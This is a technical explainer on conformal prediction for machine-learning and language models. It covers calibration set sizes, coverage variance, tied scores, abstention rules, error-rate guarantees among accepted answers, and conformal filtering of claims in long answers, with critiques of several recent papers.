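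In the earlier worked example, n = 19 and k = 18, so average coverage is 90%. The chance that a calibration set gives less than 80% coverage is 19 × 0.8^18 × 0.2 + 0.8^19, or 8.3%. This error would not average out over later questions, because they all use the same threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation of coverage is just under one percentage point, and coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, as Angelopoulos and Bates note.

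Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require Beta tables. The probability that coverage is Δ or more below the target is at most e^(−2nΔ²). The bound is valid but loose. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, it gives 45%, while the exact probability is about 2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when scores are tied, low coverage is no more likely than the Beta distribution implies. Without independence, however, this result can fail, even if the data are exchangeable, which is enough for the average guarantee. For example, suppose that someone shuffles a fixed list of 20 questions and calibrates on the first 19. The calibration set then determines the remaining question, so coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%, although it averages 90% over all the shuffles.

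### How many calibration examples are enough

A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is four at α = 0.2 and nine at α = 0.1. Both are far too few for dependable coverage. With nine examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and the probability that coverage is below 80% is 0.8^9, or 13%.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples as sufficient for most purposes. A more flexible rule comes from Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, who calculated from the Beta distribution the smallest n that keeps coverage within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, the required sizes are:

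| Target coverage | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57 | 241 | 6,142 | 24,581 |
| 85% | 42 | 189 | 4,893 | 19,587 |
| 90% | 14 | 128 | 3,448 | 13,821 |
| 95% | 19 | 29 | 1,806 | 7,278 |

Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many examples, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n. For large n, the number of examples needed is approximately 3.84 × α(1−α)/ε², where ε is the tolerance. For a 90% target and a tolerance of one point, this gives 3,456, close to the exact 3,448. A tolerance of two points takes about 860 examples, so following the advice to use 1,000 means accepting an error of slightly less than two points either way.

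The approximation fails for the smallest sizes. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so with a 90% target it can miss by more than ten points only by falling below 80%, and 14 calibration examples are enough to make that unlikely. The 19 in the last row is the minimum number of calibration examples that gives a finite threshold at α = 0.05.

These sizes apply when all examples are weighted equally. Reweighting them to correct for a distribution shift reduces the effective sample size, so a user who expects to reweight needs more examples.

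### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

A user with few labels can guard against an unlucky calibration set by accepting larger prediction sets. Instead of 90% coverage on average, they can ask for at least 90% coverage with 95% probability over calibration sets. Quach and colleagues give this kind of guarantee for sampled answers. Ordinary split conformal prediction can provide it by changing only the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold.

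*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) gives a rule for choosing the threshold from n calibration scores. Let δ be the accepted chance of a calibration set that gives coverage below 1−α. Let j be the largest number for which the probability of j or fewer failures in n independent trials, each failing with probability α, is at most δ. The threshold is the (n−j)-th smallest calibration score.

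With n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chance of four or fewer failures is 2.4% and the chance of five or fewer is 5.8%, so j is 4. The threshold is therefore the 96th smallest score, whereas the ordinary rule would use the 91st. This raises average coverage from 90% to 95%, which requires larger prediction sets. With 1,000 examples, average coverage only has to reach about 91.5%. The rule needs at least 29 examples at these settings, because with 28, even using the largest score as the threshold leaves a 5.2% chance of coverage below 90%.

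Running the same calculation in reverse gives the coverage that an ordinary threshold achieves with a chosen level of confidence. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the user can be 95% sure only that coverage is at least about 85%. Hulsman traces this kind of guarantee to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who worked out the equivalent for simple intervals in 1941.

Researchers still study small calibration sets, partly because engineers want separate thresholds for separate parts of a problem. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) give the example of aircraft design, where a team may want the error of a stress prediction for each region of the aircraft but have little data on some regions. They argue that when data are scarce, bounds on average coverage give little information about a single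 predictor. They propose a guarantee for that predictor's coverage, which approaches the standard guarantee as the calibration set grows. They study models that approximate physical simulations, but their argument doesn't depend on the kind of model.

### What a finite test set adds

A threshold with a true coverage of exactly 90% may well cover 87 or 94 of 100 test questions. For a threshold with coverage c, the number covered among m independent test questions follows a binomial distribution with success probability c. Since c varies between calibration sets according to the Beta distribution, the number covered across calibration sets follows a mixture of binomials called the beta-binomial distribution.

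Marques derives the same result from ranks alone. If the sets have covered j of the first i test questions, the chance that they cover the next one is (k+j)/(n+i+1). In the example with n = 19 and k = 18, they cover the first test question with probability 18/20. The chance for the second question is 19/21, or 90.5%, after a hit and 18/21, or 85.7%, after a miss. It falls after a miss because all the test questions share one threshold, and a miss suggests that this threshold may be too low.

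Test results are therefore not independent of one another, and the usual formula for the variance of a percentage, p(1−p)/m, is too small. The correct variance of measured coverage is

p(1−p)(n+m+1) / (m(n+2)).

The variance of measured coverage is the sum of two parts. With n calibration examples, m test examples and expected coverage p, the true coverage has variance p(1−p)/(n+2), and sampling the test set adds p(1−p)(n+1)/(m(n+2)). Only the second part shrinks as m grows. A test on a million questions would measure the coverage of one threshold very precisely, but that coverage could still be far from p.

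Because Marques's argument uses only ranks, it also applies to a shuffled benchmark, where the draws are not independent. If no scores tie, the distribution of measured coverage over random splits depends only on n, m and α, so a researcher can plot it before running the model.

Angelopoulos and Bates use this to test the code. They recommend repeating the random split at least 100 times and comparing the measured coverages with the beta-binomial distribution. The model scores each example only once, because each repeat reshuffles the stored scores. The average over R splits has a standard deviation √R times smaller than that of a single split, so with 100 splits even a small departure from the expected average suggests a bug or tied scores. Repeating the split more times doesn't show how the model would do on other data.

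### Dividing 1,000 labelled cases

Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 labelled cases and sets α at 0.2. The variance formula gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Calibration / test cases | True coverage of the threshold | Noise from the test set | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 300 / 700 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 500 / 500 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
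| 700 / 300 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 900 / 100 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Measured coverage varies least when cases are split evenly between the calibration and test sets, so an even split is best for checking whether a method reaches its target. If a fault lowered coverage from 80% to 75%, the drop would be about two standard deviations with an even split. With 100 cases in one set and the rest in the other, the drop would be only 1.2 standard deviations, which is hard to tell from chance.

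Someone who intends to use the threshold benefits more from a large calibration set. With 900 calibration cases, the threshold's true coverage will probably be within about 2.6 points of the target, compared with nearly eight points for 100 cases. The remaining 100 test cases are a weak check, because test noise alone has a standard deviation of four points. A regulator measuring the coverage of a threshold already in use would instead want as many test cases as possible.

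One way to avoid trading calibration cases for test cases is to check the method on an even split and then recalibrate on all 1,000 cases. The final threshold's coverage then has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. No cases remain to test that threshold, but the even split has already tested the code that produced it.

### An experiment with nine calibration fractions

*Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye and Wei, 2025) tests the effect of the calibration fraction, n/(n+m), among other factors. It uses eight generative VLMs with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, two each from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families. The questions come from ScienceQA, which covers school science, and MMMU, which has university-level questions about images in 30 subjects.

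Each model answered every question 36 times, with random sampling at a temperature of 1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared the answers so that Ye and Wei could group them by meaning and match them to the options. The nonconformity score of an option was one minus its share of the 36 answers. Ye and Wei discarded every question for which none of the answers was correct. They then split the rest at random 100 times for each calibration fraction and averaged the error, the share of test questions whose set missed the correct answer. At α = 0.2, the averages over the eight models were:

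| Calibration fraction | Error on ScienceQA | Error on MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| 0.3 | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| 0.4 | 0.191 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.177 |
| 0.7 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| 0.8 | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.191 | 0.177 |

Figures for single models ranged from 0.181 to 0.198 on ScienceQA and from 0.142 to 0.197 on MMMU. When Ye and Wei varied α with an even split, the average error also stayed below α, and the prediction sets shrank as α rose. They conclude that the method is robust to the calibration fraction and present this as a strength for use in healthcare and autonomous systems.

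The experiment is much weaker evidence for robustness than it looks. Random splits of one benchmark are exchangeable, so theory guarantees that, without ties, the average error is at most 0.2 and less than 1/(n+1) below it for every model and every fraction. The result therefore doesn't show whether coverage would hold at a hospital whose images differ from the ones it calibrated on.

Averaging over 100 splits also hides the variation that a user would face. Ye and Wei plot the standard deviation between splits for the even split, where it is larger on MMMU than on ScienceQA. For the other fractions, they report only averages. A user who calibrated once on 100 of 1,000 available questions could easily end up with a true error of 13% or 27%, even though the average over many such users would still be close to 20%.

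Discarding questions also makes the reported error lower than a user would see, as it does in ConU and TECP. Ye and Wei do not report how many questions they dropped. They could have kept these questions, since both benchmarks list the options and an option that never appears among the 36 answers can get a score of one.

### Why the errors were so far below 0.2

All 144 average error rates (for eight models, two benchmarks and nine fractions) were below 0.2, and many were too far below it for rounding or chance to explain. If only 300 MMMU questions remained after filtering and were split evenly, rounding would lower the expected error to 0.199, and an average over 100 splits would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. InternVL2-1B's average was 0.167, more than six standard deviations below the expected error.

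Tied scores are the most likely explanation, but this is an inference, because Ye and Wei don't report how many scores tied. The correct answer to a retained question appeared between one and 36 times, so its score could take only 36 values, which hundreds of questions had to share. When the threshold equals a value that many questions share, the sets cover all of those questions, even if fewer would be enough to reach 80%.

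Suppose 78% of correct answers score below 0.5 and another 5% score exactly 0.5. Reaching 80% coverage then requires a threshold of 0.5, which gives 83% coverage.

An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues provides a rough check on this explanation. It shows that coverage can exceed 1−α by at most the average share of scores, including the new one, that equal the threshold. If scores were spread evenly over the 36 values, that share would be 2.8%, and ties could lower the error rate to about 0.172. The lowest average error rate in the experiment, 0.142 for InternVL2-1B on MMMU, would require at least 5.8% of scores to equal the threshold.

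A pile-up of that size is plausible for a weak model, which may give the correct answer only once or twice in 36 attempts on many questions. Ye and Wei found that a large share of InternVL2-1B's scores on MMMU were near one, which made its prediction sets unusually large at α = 0.1. Their ScienceQA result for Qwen2-VL-7B is even harder to explain without ties. The model's error stopped rising once α passed 0.6, and its sets stopped shrinking, whereas with untied scores the error has to keep rising with α. One would expect a plateau if the model gave the correct answer all 36 times on a large share of the questions, because these would all score zero and no threshold could separate them.

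The average error was lowest at the smallest calibration fraction on both benchmarks. Rounding may account for part of this, since it can lower the expected error by up to about one percentage point with 90 calibration questions but by almost nothing with 800. An error below α means that the sets contain more options than needed to reach α. Breaking ties at random would bring the error back to about 0.2 and make the sets smaller.

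### Three fractions with language models

Xu and Lu ran a smaller test of the same kind on TECP, their method based on token entropy. They calibrated on 30%, 50% and 70% of the questions from TriviaQA and CoQA, with α = 0.1 and 100 random seeds. Coverage was between 94% and 100% for most models at all three fractions. Vicuna-13B reached 100% on CoQA every time. Coverage varied slightly more for Qwen2.5-3B and Vicuna-7B than for the larger models, with no clear trend. Xu and Lu also take these results as a sign of robustness, and the same objections apply.

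Coverage this far above 90% may come from how Xu and Lu calibrate. By their description, they pool the scores of all the correct answers to the calibration questions, so the threshold admits about 90% of correct answers. But a test question counts as covered if the set includes any one of its correct answers. When a model gives five correct answers to a question, the set fails to cover it only if all five score above the threshold, which happens much less often than one time in ten. Ties can hardly explain the excess, since sums of entropies are rarely equal.

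Pooling also makes the calibration set look larger than it is. If 300 questions have seven correct answers each, the rank formula uses n = 2,100. But answers to the same question tend to have similar scores, so the threshold varies more between calibration sets than it would with 2,100 independent examples. Someone planning such an experiment should look up the number of questions, not the number of answers, in Marques's table.

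### When tuning needs its own data

Many scores have settings, such as the rank penalty in RAPS, the temperature of the softmax or the weight given to answer frequency. A researcher who tunes these on labelled examples needs a third set, because reusing the calibration set voids the guarantee.

Skipping this step can lower coverage substantially when n is small. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good scores on one calibration set of 100 examples, with α = 0.1, and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets. Small sets are partly due to luck, since a threshold that happens to be too low produces smaller sets and lower coverage. If the 20 thresholds varied independently and luck alone decided which sets were smallest, the chosen score's coverage would average about 84%. Real scores are closely related, so the loss would usually be smaller, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows.

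Each score's threshold is valid before selection, but if a researcher chooses a score by its test-set results, its measured coverage on that set is no longer an unbiased estimate. Keeping the variant with the highest test coverage tends to make the reported coverage too high.

Setting aside a third set for tuning makes measured coverage only slightly more variable. If a researcher used 200 of the 1,000 cases above for tuning, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing, the standard deviation of measured coverage would be 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 without a tuning set. A researcher who fixes the settings in advance, or tunes them on another labelled dataset, does not need a third set. Tuning on other data may pick worse settings and make the prediction sets larger, but it does not affect the coverage guarantee.

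### What separate thresholds cost in labels

When each label has its own threshold, the Beta distribution applies to each label's coverage separately, with n equal to the number of calibration examples of that label. With nine examples per label, the minimum for finite thresholds at α = 0.1, each label has a 13% chance of coverage below 80%. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, about 130 would have coverage below 80%.

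With a separate threshold for each label, keeping a label's coverage within five points of 90% with 95% probability takes 128 calibration examples of that label, or 128,000 for all 1,000 labels. Even then, about 50 labels would fall outside that range by chance. A single shared threshold would need only 128 examples in total, but it would keep only the average coverage within that range with the same probability, not the coverage of each label.

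Collecting enough examples of a rare label at random requires a large sample. If a disease appears in 1% of scans, finding 128 positive cases takes about 12,800 randomly chosen scans. A hospital can instead search its records for positive scans, because the threshold for the disease depends only on scans that show it. These scans have to resemble the positive scans on which the model will be used. If the hospital collects only advanced cases, their nonconformity scores will be too low, making the threshold too low for early cases.

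When labelled examples are scarce, similar classes can share a threshold. Twenty groups of 50 classes would need about 2,560 labelled examples in total to meet the five-point tolerance. The guarantee then applies to each group as a whole, so a class within a group may still have low coverage.

Measuring coverage for each class divides the test set in the same way. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest coverage in any group, or among prediction sets of any given size, as a sign of uneven performance. With few test examples per group, the lowest figure can be alarmingly low by chance. If all 1,000 labels had a true coverage of 90% and the test set contained ten images of each, about 13 labels would still show coverage of 60% or less.

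## Using prediction sets to flag wrong answers in high-stakes settings

A doctor or bank clerk usually needs either one answer to act on or a clear sign that the model should not supply one. Commonly, the system gives an answer only if the prediction set holds exactly one option. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it withholds the answer or passes the question to a person.

In the earlier worked example, an option needed a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. Two options met that threshold, so a person would decide. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, only the first option would enter the set, and the system would answer.

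The rule saves the most work when many sets hold exactly one option. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that balances average set size against the probability that a set does not hold exactly one option. It often reduces that probability substantially, for example by 20%, while increasing the average set size only slightly. The system then answers more often, but the method does not control how many of those answers are right.

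### Errors among single-answer sets

Suppose a system with 90% coverage handles 1,000 questions, so 100 prediction sets miss the correct answer. If 400 sets hold one option and 80 of the misses fall among them, 20% of the single-option answers are wrong. The other 600 sets miss only 20 times, which is coverage of nearly 97%. Overall coverage matches the 90% guarantee, but anyone who takes 90% as the reliability of a single-option answer would greatly underestimate its chance of being wrong.

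Coverage does set a weak limit on the error rate among single-answer sets. That rate cannot exceed the overall miss rate divided by the share of sets that hold one answer, which here is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If only one set in ten holds a single answer, the limit is 100%, so every answer given could be wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) illustrate this in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* with two labels and 90% coverage. One system returns a correct single label 80% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time and both labels otherwise, so about 11% of its single-label answers are wrong. Another returns both labels 90% of the time and a wrong single label otherwise, so all its single-label answers are wrong.

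With two labels, the error rate can be worked out exactly. A set with both labels is always correct and an empty set always misses, so the remaining misses must be wrong single answers. If the overall miss rate is exactly α, the error rate among single answers is

(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-answer sets).

For example, with two possible labels and α = 0.1, if 2% of sets are empty and 50% hold one label, then 16% of the single-label answers are wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the formula for this error rate but notes that it is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the two shares in advance. Operators can estimate them by counting sets once the system is running. With more than two possible labels, the formula gives only an upper limit, because sets of two or three labels can also miss the correct one.

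Lowering α does not reliably fix this problem. At α = 0.05, the system above would leave the correct answer out of about 50 of its 1,000 sets, but the sets would also be larger. If only 150 sets still held one option and 35 of those left out the correct answer, 23% of the single-option answers would be wrong, which is worse than before.

Single-answer sets tend to contain the right answer more often than other sets. Mehrtens and colleagues trained image classifiers on seven kinds of skin lesion and calibrated APS on 500 images. The single-label sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target required, although coverage for the melanoma class fell short of it. They attribute this result to the classifier, whose most confident predictions are usually its most accurate, and argue that conformal prediction adds nothing here over keeping the most confident predictions. When they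 grouped the seven conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the sets contained both and were of no use to a clinician.

### What set size can and cannot reveal

A large set is a sign of doubt, but it doesn't identify a hallucination. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the threshold from the worked example gives a set of three options, and the top one may well be correct. A set can also be large because an open question has several good answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to name a European capital, for which "London" and "Paris" are equally good.

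Small sets are more dangerous than large ones. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.93 and the correct one 0.04, the set contains only the wrong option, and the rule treats the question as safe. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether samples agree cannot detect an error the model makes with complete confidence.

### Limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions

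A system can also do without the set. It generates one answer, measures its confidence in that answer and responds only above a calibrated cut-off. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues built such a system with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023:

1. The model answers the question once at a temperature of zero, then ten more times with random sampling.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten samples agree with the first answer, given the question.
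3. If the count is below a cut-off, the system abstains. Otherwise it returns the first answer.

The labels are reference answers for n calibration questions. The cut-off is the lowest at which the number of wrong answers given, plus one, is at most α(n+1). With 800 questions and α = 0.1, this allows up to 79 wrong answers.

The resulting guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the example with 1,000 questions, 80 wrong answers are 8% of the total and satisfy a 10% limit, even though they are 20% of the answers given. Dividing by all questions simplifies the proof because raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers, so this error rate never rises. The error rate among the answers given can rise if a higher cut-off removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

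Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. They compared a score based on agreement between samples with a simpler one, the log-probability of the first answer. The last column below shows the wrong answers divided by the share of questions answered.

| Dataset and α | Score | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
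|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.1 | Agreement | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 0.1 | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | Agreement | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 10% |

These results use the largest calibration sets, with 800 and 3,200 questions. The method's guarantee held in every row, but on TriviaQA the agreement score was a poor guide to which questions to answer. Another calibration method in the same experiment abstained on only 24% of questions, and about 19% of its answers were wrong, so abstaining on far more questions barely reduced the share of wrong answers. The TriviaQA test set had only 200 questions, so these percentages are rough.

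A variant that scored answers by the number of agreeing samples abstained on every TriviaQA question at α = 0.1, probably because all ten samples agreed on a wrong answer for more than about one question in ten. Even the strictest cut-off would then have exceeded the error limit.

Grading long answers adds some uncertainty. On 100 hand-checked pairs from Temporal Sequences, using a standard word-overlap measure led to 45 mistakes, while prompting the model itself led to four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the 3.5% they measured.

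### Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs

Someone who acts on the accepted answers cares about the share of them that are wrong. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) limits the average of this share, known as the false discovery rate. The method needs graded outputs, some to train a small model that predicts whether an output is correct and the rest for calibration.

Each new output then gets a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration outputs and k is the number of those that are wrong and have a predicted score at least as high as the new output's. A small p-value means that few wrong calibration outputs scored this high. The probability that a new output is wrong and has a p-value of at most t is at most t.

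Of 100 new outputs, on average no more than five are both wrong and have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 50 outputs have p-values that low, accepting all 50 should lead to an error rate of about 10% at most. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, uses this reasoning to find the largest group of outputs to accept for a target error rate α. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and accepts the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

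Whether the system accepts an output therefore depends on the rest of the batch. This works better for a hospital that processes a night's scans together than for a chatbot that has to reply at once. The limit applies on average over batches, so a single batch can exceed it.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with two older models, in batches of 500 questions. The predictor used signals such as agreement among 20 sampled answers and the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. With an error limit of 5%, the method kept up to 50% of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from OPT-13B, which was wrong about half the time. Taking the model's own estimate at face value exceeded the error limit and kept fewer correct answers.

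A few hundred graded examples are reportedly enough, but 100 can be too few. In the reported set-up, 70 of the 100 go to training and tuning, leaving 30 for calibration, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 3.2%. At a 5% limit, the procedure then accepts nothing unless at least 323 of the 500 new outputs score higher than every wrong calibration output.

A related method reports only the informative prediction sets. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) lets the user define what counts as informative, for example a set with at most two labels, or one that excludes a class such as "healthy". The method limits the share of reported sets that miss the true label.

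### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

A limit that holds on average can still be exceeded with an unlucky calibration set. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with ConU, aims to keep the error rate among accepted answers below α with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets.

For each possible uncertainty cut-off, COIN counts the accepted calibration answers and how many of them are wrong. It then uses the standard Clopper–Pearson interval for percentages to compute the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with those counts. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, a cut-off that accepts 200 calibration answers passes if 21 are wrong and fails if 22 are. COIN chooses the loosest cut-off that passes, to accept as many answers as possible.

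Under the formal rule, a cut-off passes only if every stricter cut-off also passes, which prevents a bad one from getting several chances to pass by luck. But the strictest cut-offs accept too few answers to pass. With fewer than 19 accepted answers, the upper limit on the error rate is above 15% even if none is wrong. A user should therefore fix a reasonable starting point in advance. Wang and colleagues also describe taking the largest cut-off that passes, because error nearly always rises with the cut-off, but this weakens the formal guarantee.

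COIN was tested on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and TriviaQA using models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and on image questions using five VLMs. On CommonsenseQA with an error limit of 15%, it kept 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 49% for Conformal Alignment. However, this limit was easy to meet, because accepting every answer would have given an error rate of about 16.5%.

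The comparison also favours COIN. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials and counted a method as keeping no correct answers in any trial where its test error exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment is designed to have an average error close to the limit, so its error may exceed the limit in a large share of trials without breaking its guarantee. This scoring rule probably also explains an odd result with Vicuna-13B, where a looser statistical bound appeared to keep 92% of correct answers and the tighter one 79%. A looser bound accepts fewer answers, so it can score higher only by exceeding the limit less often.

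| Method | What it limits | Labels needed | Correct answers kept | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Wrong answers as a share of all questions, on average | Reference answers for calibration | Not reported | 65% (TriviaQA, α = 0.1) |
| Gui and colleagues | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong, on average | A few hundred graded outputs, some for training | Up to 50% (TriviaQA, α = 0.05) | About 60% |
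| Wang and colleagues | Share of accepted answers that are wrong, for most calibration sets | Graded answers for calibration | 85% (CommonsenseQA, α = 0.15) | About 17% |

The last two figures in the final column are estimates based on each model's accuracy and the share of correct answers kept. The rows differ in model, dataset and target, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

Guarantees of this kind can require many labelled examples. Mehrtens and colleagues applied a similar method to image patches from tissue slides, which their classifiers labelled as tumour or normal with 97.6% accuracy. With 1,000 calibration images, the accuracy they could guarantee stopped rising once they rejected about 40% of the patches. Raising it further took 10,000 images.

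### A gate that needs no labels

*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids the expense of labels by using only the text of several responses to each question. A small language model converts each response into a vector of length one, and responses with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The method measures how closely each response's vector aligns with the others and rejects responses that differ too much, using a threshold taken from earlier questions.

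Under the guarantee, a new response generated in the same way will pass with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee is about how typical the response is, not whether it is true. Suppose nine of ten responses give the same wrong answer, and the tenth is correct and points in an unrelated direction. On the method's scale, where zero means full agreement, the wrong responses score about 0.05 and the correct one scores 0.68. If the threshold lies between these scores, the gate removes the only correct response.

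Pang and colleagues add a second step that links the gate to factual accuracy, and this step does need reference answers during calibration. It finds a strictness setting at which the responses that pass are better than the rejected ones by a chosen margin, which should hold for a new question with probability at least 1−α. Once the setting is fixed, the gate runs without labels. The guarantee is only relative, so responses that pass can still be wrong.

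The responses that passed were closer to the reference answers on all four question-answering datasets, but Pang and colleagues had deliberately added noisy outliers to the responses, which probably made the bad ones easier to spot. On NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, coverage was 89% against a target of 95%. They attribute the shortfall to small groups of near-identical responses with almost tied scores. Ties normally push coverage up, so that explanation seems incomplete.

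### Medical questions and X-ray reports

In medicine, the one-option rule can leave a lot of work for people. In the ConU experiments described earlier, LLaMA-2-7B's sets for medical exam questions averaged 4.28 answers at α = 0.1, with at most ten answers in each. At least 36% of those sets must therefore have contained more than one answer, and the real share was probably much higher. LLaMA-2-7B is small and old, so a current model should need less human help.

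Gui and colleagues applied Conformal Alignment to a generative VLM that writes chest X-ray reports. The model combines an image encoder with GPT-2, and they trained it further on part of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. They envisage a workflow in which doctors use the accepted reports in decisions and human experts handle the other scans. The error rate stayed within the limit over 500 runs, and about 500 reference reports were enough. The method kept a smaller share of the correct reports than of the correct trivia answers. They attribute this to a harder task and a model trained on few examples.

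The definition of a correct report matters more here than the statistics. The program CheXbert extracts 14 yes-or-no findings from each report, and Gui and colleagues count a generated report as correct if at least 12 match the radiologist's. A report that finds nothing wrong could therefore count as correct for a patient who has one serious condition. Even a 1% limit on the error rate would allow such reports through, because they are not counted as errors. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human judges can disagree, and suggest repeating the work with human grades.

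### Robots that ask for help

The same rule also applies in robotics. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, treat LLM planning as a multiple-choice problem and use conformal prediction to measure the planner's uncertainty. If a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the prediction set may include an option for each bowl, and the robot should ask which one the person means.

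Tasks with several steps need a stricter guarantee, because misses build up over the steps as they do over the tokens of a long answer. One remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, giving each task the nonconformity score of its worst step. With the usual threshold, the prediction sets then contain the correct answer at every step of a new task with probability at least 1−α, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. This produces larger sets and more questions for the person.

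Asking for help also makes coverage more useful. If the person always picks the right option when the set contains it, the robot and the person together fail only when the set omits that option, so their combined failure rate is at most α. This bound holds no matter how the omissions are divided between small and large sets, so coverage suits a system that always has a person available better than one that simply withholds answers.

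### What the person does with the set

People do not always pick the right answer from a prediction set. Gui and colleagues point out that a set with at least one good answer still leaves the user to work out which one it is. Wang and colleagues argue that the wrong candidates severely limit the practical value of such sets, citing Cresswell and colleagues' *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025).

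A prediction set can make an expert less accurate. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time without help can be right at most 90% of the time if she must choose from sets with 90% coverage, so she should be able to overrule the set. A trainee who is right 70% of the time could gain a lot from the same sets, since they remove most of the wrong options. Whether either does better in practice depends on how much they trust the sets, which only an experiment with people can measure.

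All the tests of abstention and selection above, including those of Conformal Alignment and COIN, used stored questions and images, so the results did not affect any patient's treatment or reach any customer. In real use, the people who take over these decisions may be slower or less careful than researchers assume in a benchmark, especially if the system sends them 60% of the cases.

Errors are also harder to detect in deployment, because experts check the cases on which the system abstains but not the answers it accepts, where a confident error does the most harm. A hospital can fix this by having experts review a random sample of accepted answers too. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it would need a sample of 299 with no errors.

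## Removing unsupported claims from long answers

Claim filtering splits a long answer, such as a biography or an X-ray report, into separate claims and removes those whose support score falls below a calibrated threshold. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, every claim it keeps is correct. Often only some of the claims in a long answer are wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is true 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are true only 36% of the time. Abstaining on every answer that contains a mistake would throw away a lot of correct text, and a set of several biographies, one of them accurate, would be of little use to a reader.

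### Setting the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted split conformal prediction to this goal. Their method works as follows:

1. Split each of n calibration answers into claims and have someone mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a support score, which is high when the claim is likely to be true.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true.
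4. Sort these n thresholds and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before.
5. Split and score each new answer, remove every claim that scores at or below this threshold, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and the third and fifth are false. The answer's threshold is 0.60, which removes both false claims and the true one at 0.50. Nine such answers might have thresholds of 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the filter uses the eighth smallest threshold, 0.70. If the claims in a new answer score 0.92, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first two.

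The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. By the usual rank argument, the probability is 8/10 that this threshold is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

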